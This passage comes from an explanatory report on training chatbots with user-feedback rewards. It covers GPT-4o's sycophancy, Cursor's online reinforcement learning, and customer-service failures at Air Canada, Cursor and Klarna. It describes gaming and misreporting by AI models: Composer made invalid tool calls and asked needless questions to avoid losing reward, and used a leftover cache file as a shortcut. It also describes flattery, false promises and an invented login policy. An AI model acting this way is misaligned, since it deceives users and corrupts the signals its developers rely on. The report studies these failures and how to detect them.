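The frank answer scores higher at *w* = 0.3, by 0.71 to 0.69, but the flattering one scores higher at *w* = 0.4, by 0.72 to 0.68. The two scores are equal when *w* is one third. Any other change that shrinks the main signal's share of the total also favours the flattering answer.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report training the same model with and without the thumbs signal. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, also reports that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. This supports the explanation but is not independent evidence, because it also comes from inside the company.

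#### What the tests missed

The model did well in OpenAI's offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test appeared to like it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, they were also more likely to return to it daily. The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on thumbs ratings. Microsoft created the same weakness when it trained and judged its bot with the same survey question.

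Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the new model "felt" slightly off. Members of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate the user and to keep the conversation going. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the testers had only their impressions as evidence. The company released the model on the strength of its good numbers and later called this the wrong decision.

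Public complaints began immediately, and OpenAI decided to withdraw the update within two days of its full release. It is unclear why the A/B test showed so little sign of the problem. Perhaps people enjoy a compliment in a single reply but find it ridiculous when they see everyone else getting the same ones.

#### What changed afterwards

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let interested users try some models early. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as hallucination, deception or personality, even when A/B tests looked good.

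Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late-March version OpenAI restored after the withdrawal was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it because reverting to an older one would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. GPT-5, which replaced it as the default in August 2025, was less validating, but some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had better tests by then, but it still had a commercial reason to make ChatGPT more pleasing.

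#### Flattery in customer service

A support chatbot can flatter customers by agreeing that the company is at fault or that they deserve a refund. This is easier to test for than ChatGPT's flattery, because testers can check the chatbot's answers against the company's written rules. If the limit for refunds is 30 days, for example, a tester can ask for one on day 45 and see whether the chatbot agrees.

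Flattery brought people back to ChatGPT, but a support chatbot that agrees too readily can cost the company money. The company therefore has more reason to look for mistakes that favour the customer than for mistakes that favour itself. If a friendly reply talks a customer out of a refund he was owed, the company saves money and he may still give the conversation five stars.

The worst harms in the New York Times report are less likely to occur with customer-service chatbots, because most people contact support about one problem and leave. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, and described some who used it for hours every day.

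### Coding assistants that learn within hours

Cursor, which makes software for programmers, has published the most detail on how it continuously trains models on live user reactions. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept or ignore. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the reward trains the model to make no suggestion when its prediction is likely to be wrong.

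In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the programmer accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model gains by making a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. The reward Cursor actually uses also takes account of the suggestion's size.

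Training follows a rule called the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right].$$

θ stands for the model's internal numbers, *s* for the situation and *a* for the action. The rule makes actions with a positive reward more likely and those with a negative reward less likely. The average is over actions the current model takes, so using data from an older version biases it. Cursor therefore releases an updated model and collects new reactions to it every 1.5 to 2 hours.

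The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore rose by about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so programmers got about as much use from Tab with fewer interruptions.

A support company could use the same reward to teach a chatbot when to transfer a customer to a person. If a solved problem earns 0.3, a failed answer earns −0.7 and a transfer earns 0, the chatbot gains by answering only when it has at least a 70% chance of success. But this works only if the company sees the failures. Suppose every customer the chatbot helps confirms it, while half of those it fails leave without responding. If the company ignores them, the threshold drops to 54%. If it counts them as solved, the threshold drops to 40%, and the chatbot will answer many customers it should have transferred.

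#### Two reward hacks

Cursor then applied live training to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects users' responses, turns them into rewards, updates the model, runs it through standard tests and releases it. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error, and faster responses alone could account for some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

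Jackson and colleagues also report two ways Composer exploited its reward. Composer often has to call tools, for instance to read a file, and Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example never brought a negative reward. If a task has a 20% chance of success, with +1 for success and −1 for failure, a valid attempt earns −0.6 on average and an invalid call in effect earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

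Part of Composer's reward also depended on the edits it made. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. The share of responses with an edit fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

Customer service has close equivalents of both. Microsoft left conversations without a survey answer out of its training data, and Intercom leaves "constrained" conversations out of its resolution rate. If a company used either measure to train a chatbot that writes its own replies, the chatbot could learn to get difficult conversations excluded, for example by prompting customers to ask for a person before they had explained the problem.

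Clarifying questions are harder to reward correctly. Training on heart reactions roughly halved the number of follow-up questions Meta's model asked, while Composer's reward led it to ask too many. Neither reward measured whether a question was necessary. A support company could have staff judge this in a sample of conversations.

#### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training but also harder to get away with. They say that a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object. If the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition.

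That condition can fail. Real users' thumbs ratings of GPT-4o rewarded the behaviour that OpenAI had to withdraw. In Cursor's own example, the reward did not capture the problem of excessive questions, which was found through monitoring instead.

The argument is stronger for programming than for customer service. A programmer can run the code, usually responds within an hour of an edit, and, like Cursor, wants code that works. A support customer can't look inside the billing system and may not discover for weeks that a promise was false. The company also gains if a customer who is owed money mistakenly gives up.

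Developers also sometimes notice cheating in artificial tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a later version that Cursor trained on 25 times as many artificial tasks as its predecessor. In one task, the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. It found a leftover cache file and used it to work out part of the deleted code. Cursor caught this and other shortcuts with its monitoring tools.

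The same version of Composer learned partly from written hints, a method that could suit customer service better than live reactions. When the model made a mistake partway through a long task, Cursor inserted a short reminder, such as a list of the available tools, just before that point. Cursor then trained the model to make choices without the reminder that were more like those it made with it. This eases the credit assignment problem because the correction applies to the step that went wrong.

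In the refund example, the reminder could be that the limit is 30 days and this customer is on day 45. The model would learn to answer as if it had just read the rule, and the customer's disappointment would not count against the model. Someone would still have to find the conversations with false promises, including those that customers had rated highly.

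## Case reports, complaints and surveys

Tribunals, consumer bodies and survey companies often hear from customers long after a conversation has ended, so they record failures that a company's own feedback can miss. No source on the failures described here shows that reward training caused them, so they can't be presented as examples of reward hacking. Missing information, cost-cutting and weak models could explain many of them. The failures are still useful for testing a reward signal, because one can ask what score it would have given each conversation.

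### Promises that failed later

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt booked at full price that day, bought a return ticket on 16 November and applied for the reduced fare on 17 November.

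*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, records that Air Canada's staff later told Moffatt that the airline did not accept such claims. It gives no date for this, but Moffatt still trusted the chatbot's answer when applying, and so learned it was wrong at least six days after the chat. On 8 February 2023, 89 days after the chat, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

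The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning that it carelessly gave a customer false information and the customer lost money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, told customers. The tribunal answered that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

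The decision does not mention a survey. If Air Canada had asked "Did this solve your problem?" at the end of the chat, Moffatt would probably have answered "yes", because the reply was clear and welcome. Even Moffatt's first application, six days later, would have fallen outside Zendesk's 72-hour wait and Fin's longest recontact window. The correct answer might have scored worse and lost Air Canada two sales, since the tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at such short notice for the full fare.

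A satisfaction reward could therefore have favoured the false answer, but we don't know whether one produced it. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, and *A Word of Caution*, a note by the Canadian law firm McMillan, points out that it is unclear from the decision whether the chatbot used AI at all. An employee may have written the false answer by mistake.

HK01's *消委會｜客服投訴個案首三季升60% 8號風球經AI客服門票改期失敗* reports a similar case from Hong Kong in 2026. A customer asked a ticket platform's AI chatbot whether she could change the date if there was a typhoon warning on the day of an event. It told her she could, so she bought three tickets for about HK$400. The warning came, and the next day the chatbot could not change the date. She couldn't reach a person by chat or telephone, and her email got no reply for several days. The platform changed her tickets only after she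 went to the Consumer Council.

The platform said that, according to its chat log, she had never typed "transfer to human" or clicked the button for staff. She replied that she had told the chatbot she couldn't find a human. Her first conversation would have looked like a success, and an escalation count based on those two triggers would not have included her request in the second. If the platform trained its chatbot to reduce escalations, the reward signal would not reflect this failure.

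### The rule that Cursor's bot invented

In April 2025, the support bot for Cursor, a coding tool, gave customers a false answer that they disliked. Users had found that switching between devices logged them out. Fortune reports that users who contacted support got an email from the bot, under the name "Sam", calling the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy. The email, which eWeek quotes, presented one device per subscription as "a core security feature", but Cursor had no such policy.

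Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reproduces the response of Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company. He told users they could use several machines, and said the company was investigating whether a change to session security had caused the logouts. He also apologised and said the company would label AI replies. Fortune and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* both mention reports of cancelled subscriptions, but neither gives a number.

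A reward based on survey answers would probably have discouraged Sam's reply, because customers were angry about it. But a "no" in a survey does not show whether the rule customers disliked was invented or real. In this case, customers exposed the error by discussing it in public.

A reward that counted a customer's silence as success might have favoured the same reply. Customers who believe that a company is logging them out on purpose have little reason to ask support for a fix, and some will leave without replying. Cursor trains its coding models on users' live reactions, but no source shows that it trained Sam this way, and a language model can invent a policy simply because it lacks the right information.

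### Klarna's satisfaction figures

Klarna (2024), a Swedish payments company, announced in February that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer-service chats. The company said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and that the average time to resolve an inquiry had dropped from 11 minutes to less than two. OpenAI, which supplied the language model, published the same claims.

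The fall in repeat inquiries usefully supplements the satisfaction score, but Klarna's assistant had been live for only a month, so the figure could not include problems that took longer to appear. Klarna did not explain in its announcement how it decided that two inquiries concerned the same problem. TechRadar suggested that inquiries might have fallen partly because some people did not want to deal with a chatbot again.

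Equal satisfaction scores would not mean that the assistant was as good as a person at the same task if Klarna's staff received the harder third of the conversations. To compare them fairly, Klarna would have had to assign similar questions to people and to the assistant at random.

By May 2025, Klarna was hiring customer-service staff again and promising that customers could always speak to a human. Chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski admitted to Bloomberg that relying on automation had lowered the quality of service, and said that quality suffers when cost becomes the main criterion. Mezha.Media's *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки* summarises the interview in Ukrainian.

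The same month, a Klarna spokesperson told CX Dive that response times had improved by 82% since launch and that repeat issues had fallen by 25%. Klarna may have been repeating its figures from February 2024, since the drop from 11 minutes to two that it reported then is also 82%. If so, the figures describe an earlier period and don't conflict with Siemiatkowski's statement. If they were new, customers were coming back with the same issue less often while Klarna's chief executive considered the service too poor. He blamed the emphasis on cost, and no source reports that Klarna trained the assistant on satisfaction scores.

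By 2026 Klarna was combining extensive automation with a promise of human help, rather than replacing its chatbot with people. The assistant still handled two-thirds of inquiries in May 2025, and the new staffing scheme began with only two agents. CNA's *Sweden's Klarna swings to loss as fast growth hikes costs* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Klarna still credited AI with helping it shrink its workforce, while Siemiatkowski expected more of the remaining jobs to be about human relationships. Semafor's July interview, *Klarna on the fight for ‘top of wallet’* (2026), discusses what people "got wrong" about Klarna's use of AI to save money.

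### Counting complaints

The China Consumers Association handled 985,928 complaints in the first half of 2026, slightly fewer than a year earlier. China Daily's *Consumer complaints related to AI customer service grow nationwide* (2026) reports a notable increase in complaints to the association about AI customer service and general AI tools, but gives no separate count for them. Nearly 27% of all complaints concerned after-sales service, but that category also covers service by people, so the figure does not measure how often chatbots fail.

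The association's examples include a woman who was locked out of her home with a six-month-old baby when her smart lock failed. The company's hotline offered only a robot, and after about 50 minutes she paid for a locksmith. In another case, an AI agent told a man that the price of a used car included the transfer fee, so he paid a deposit. A salesperson then asked him for another 1,000 yuan. Like Moffatt, he could have rated the chat highly before he discovered the error.

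Zhengzhou Daily's *人工客服玩起“躲猫猫”* (2025) cites a figure from China's market regulator that complaints about automated customer service in online shopping rose 56.3% in 2024. ECNS's *China logs nearly 1 million consumer complaints in H1* (2026) links the latest increase to businesses' wider use of AI. Wider use can raise the number of complaints even if the complaint rate falls. For example, if complaints rise by half while chatbot conversations double, the rate falls by a quarter.

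am730's *客服投訴逾宗 爆升六成 消委會倡保留真人客服支援渠道* gives Hong Kong's complaint figures for the first nine months of 2026, and SBS's *소비자단체 "AI 오류라고 환불 거부…피해 구제 강화해야* reports an analysis by South Korean consumer groups.

| Place and period | Complaints about AI or automated service | Total from which they come |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland China, January–June 2026 | No separate count | 985,928 complaints of all kinds |
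| Hong Kong, January–September 2026 | 158, up 143% | 3,078 complaints about customer service |
| South Korea, January–June 2026 | 553 | 2,025 consumer cases involving AI |

In Hong Kong, complaints about customer service rose by 1,152. Complaints about AI service made up only about 93 of that increase, or about 8%, and complaints about long waits to get through grew fastest. South Korea's 553 cases are 27% of consumer cases about AI, not of chatbot conversations.

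#### Bank chatbots in the United States

In June 2023, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published *Chatbots in consumer finance*, which estimates that 37% of the US population used a bank chatbot in 2022. The report describes "doom loops", in which a chatbot repeats unhelpful answers and offers no way to reach a person. On the day a credit-card payment was due, a virtual assistant kept sending one customer in circles, and the customer expected a late fee. Another person, disputing a debt, was told to log in to an account they did not have.

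The report quotes individual complaints as examples of what can go wrong, but it gives neither a total nor a sampling method, so readers can't tell how common these problems are. In one complaint, a customer said that a bank's chat service repeatedly promised to open a dispute and never did. This resembles the false booking claims in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, but the customer wrote of "agents", who may have been people.

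Much of the banking industry then used simple chatbots that followed rules or matched keywords, which is enough to explain many of these loops. The CFPB also cites an estimate that chatbots save about $0.70 per interaction, and warns that automated systems may be less likely than staff to waive fees. A bank could therefore profit from poor service even if its chatbot did not learn from customers.

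#### Targets for the people who run the service

Some Chinese online shops use chatbots to meet a response-time target that shopping platforms set. 任 (2025), in *AI客服是助力或扯後腿？*, cites a customer-service worker who said that platforms assess sellers on whether they reply within three minutes. The worker said that sellers know the chatbots are not very good but use them anyway.

This is an example of Goodhart's law that doesn't involve training the chatbot. The platform rewards sellers for replying quickly, so they send quick replies that may not help. If a company's chatbot gives fast but useless answers, the company should therefore check the targets set for its managers and suppliers as well as the reward signal.

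### What surveys add

Consumer surveys reach people who ignored the company's own questionnaire. The most widely quoted is Qualtrics' *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025), which draws on more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries. Nearly one in five of those who had used AI for customer service said it "did not provide any benefit at all", in the wording reported by CX Dive. Qualtrics, which sells software for managing customer feedback, calls this a failure rate almost four times as high as for AI use in general.

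The other four-fifths did not necessarily get their problems solved. A customer who received a quick answer that later proved wrong may still have seen some benefit. The result also rests on fewer people than the headline sample suggests. Willing, in *Qualtrics Finds Cynicism Around AI Threatens Customer Loyalty*, reports that around 80% of respondents had not recently dealt with AI customer service. If that held in all 14 countries and the question covered only recent users, about 4,000 people answered it, or fewer than 300 per country on average.

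A YouGov survey for Pegasystems, a software vendor, produced a harsher result. According to Channel Dive, 46% of more than 4,700 consumers in North America and the UK said AI customer service "rarely" or "never" led to success. Respondents were giving a general impression, in which a few memorable failures can outweigh many routine successes, so the figure does not mean that 46% of conversations fail.

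### Customers missing from the data

Qualtrics also asked what people do after a bad experience with a company, whether or not a chatbot was involved. 29% tell the company directly, while 30% tell nobody, up nine percentage points since 2021. A company that learns only from direct feedback would miss most of these experiences.

Some customers also stop using the chatbot. In a survey of 3,566 customers in February and March 2026, Gartner (2026) found that only 27% said they would try one again after a negative experience. Suppose a chatbot serves 1,000 customers, always solving the simple problems of 700 and always failing the other 300. If all 700 return with similar problems next month but only 27% of the others do, the chatbot serves 781 people and solves 700 problems. Its true success rate has risen from 70% to 90%, although the chatbot has not improved. People may not do what they say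 they would, but even a weaker effect would make the chatbot look better than it is.

The CFPB says chatbots fail more often for people with limited English and people with limited access to technology. Zhengzhou Daily describes an older woman in Chongqing who wanted a television repaired, got lost in a telephone menu and could not reach a person. If such customers give up before the survey appears, the company's satisfaction score will overrepresent people who find its chatbot easy to use. This gap is likely but unproven, because none of these sources measures how often such customers answer surveys.

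Access to staff can also depend on knowing what to type. 聯合新聞網's *大陸AI客服難溝通？* describes a customer in Beijing who failed several times to reach a person, then typed that she would complain to the regulator and was connected in five seconds. Unnamed industry insiders said that difficult transfers put off customers who lack patience or don't know such tricks, and that this keeps complaint figures down. Escalation data from such a system would overrepresent persistent customers.

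Even a follow-up survey of randomly chosen customers could miss the same people if it were only online or in a language they struggle with, so the company should also telephone customers and speak to them in their own language.

### Rules on reaching a human

A non-binding Chinese national standard on how chatbots and human agents should work together, GB/T 47746-2026, took effect on 1 September 2026. According to unwire.hk's *網購 AI 答非所問有得救 中國 9 月推客服新標準 規定緊急情況即轉真人* (2026), a chatbot should automatically transfer customers to a human agent if they clearly refuse automated service, if people or property are in urgent danger, or if the chatbot takes too long to respond. The company should pass on the chat history, tell customers how long they must wait, and give older people priority.

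Under this standard, the woman locked out with her baby should have reached a person. The published technical targets are a response within two seconds and at least 85% accuracy in understanding what customers mean. A chatbot could meet both targets and still make a false promise, so they can't replace checking whether it solved the problem.

The China Consumers Association also relies on Article 20 of the country's consumer protection law, which requires businesses to give truthful and complete information. According to Internet Info Agency's *CAA Report* (2026), the association considers a chatbot's answers part of a company's service, and says companies must therefore provide a convenient transfer to staff. It is less obvious how a duty to be truthful supports this second point than the first. In the article by 任, law professor Zhao Zhongkui called for an amendment expressly requiring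 businesses with chatbots to offer human service too, which suggests that existing law did not clearly require it.

In its report, the CFPB reminds banks that existing federal consumer laws apply to chatbots, so a bank may break the law if its chatbot fails to recognise that a customer is disputing a charge. The report does not create a right to a human agent. Other countries have their own consumer laws, so neither the Chinese standard nor the CFPB's report settles what companies must offer there.

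### Which records would show the cause

To establish why a chatbot gave a harmful answer, an investigator would need internal records that complaints and surveys don't contain.

| Possible cause | Records to examine |
|---|---|
| Missing or outdated information | The help articles and prewritten replies available to the chatbot on that day |
| A weak model | Repeated answers to the same question when the model has the correct article |
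| Cost-cutting | Transfer rules, staffing levels, waiting times and the reasons managers gave for changing them |
| Reward training | The reward formula, the scores for true and false answers, and copies of the model from before and after training |

If Air Canada's chatbot had been a language model, for example, an investigator could take one copy from before reward training and one from after, and ask each copy Moffatt's question 500 times with the same help articles. If the share of false answers rose from 2% to 20% after training, and the reward signal scored those answers higher than correct ones, reward training would be a probable cause. If both copies gave the false answer 20% of the time, the investigator should look for another cause.

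Companies often change several things at once, as OpenAI did in the GPT-4o update, so the investigator should train a third copy in the same way but without the satisfaction reward. If this copy gave the false answer as often as the fully trained one, the satisfaction reward would not explain the increase.
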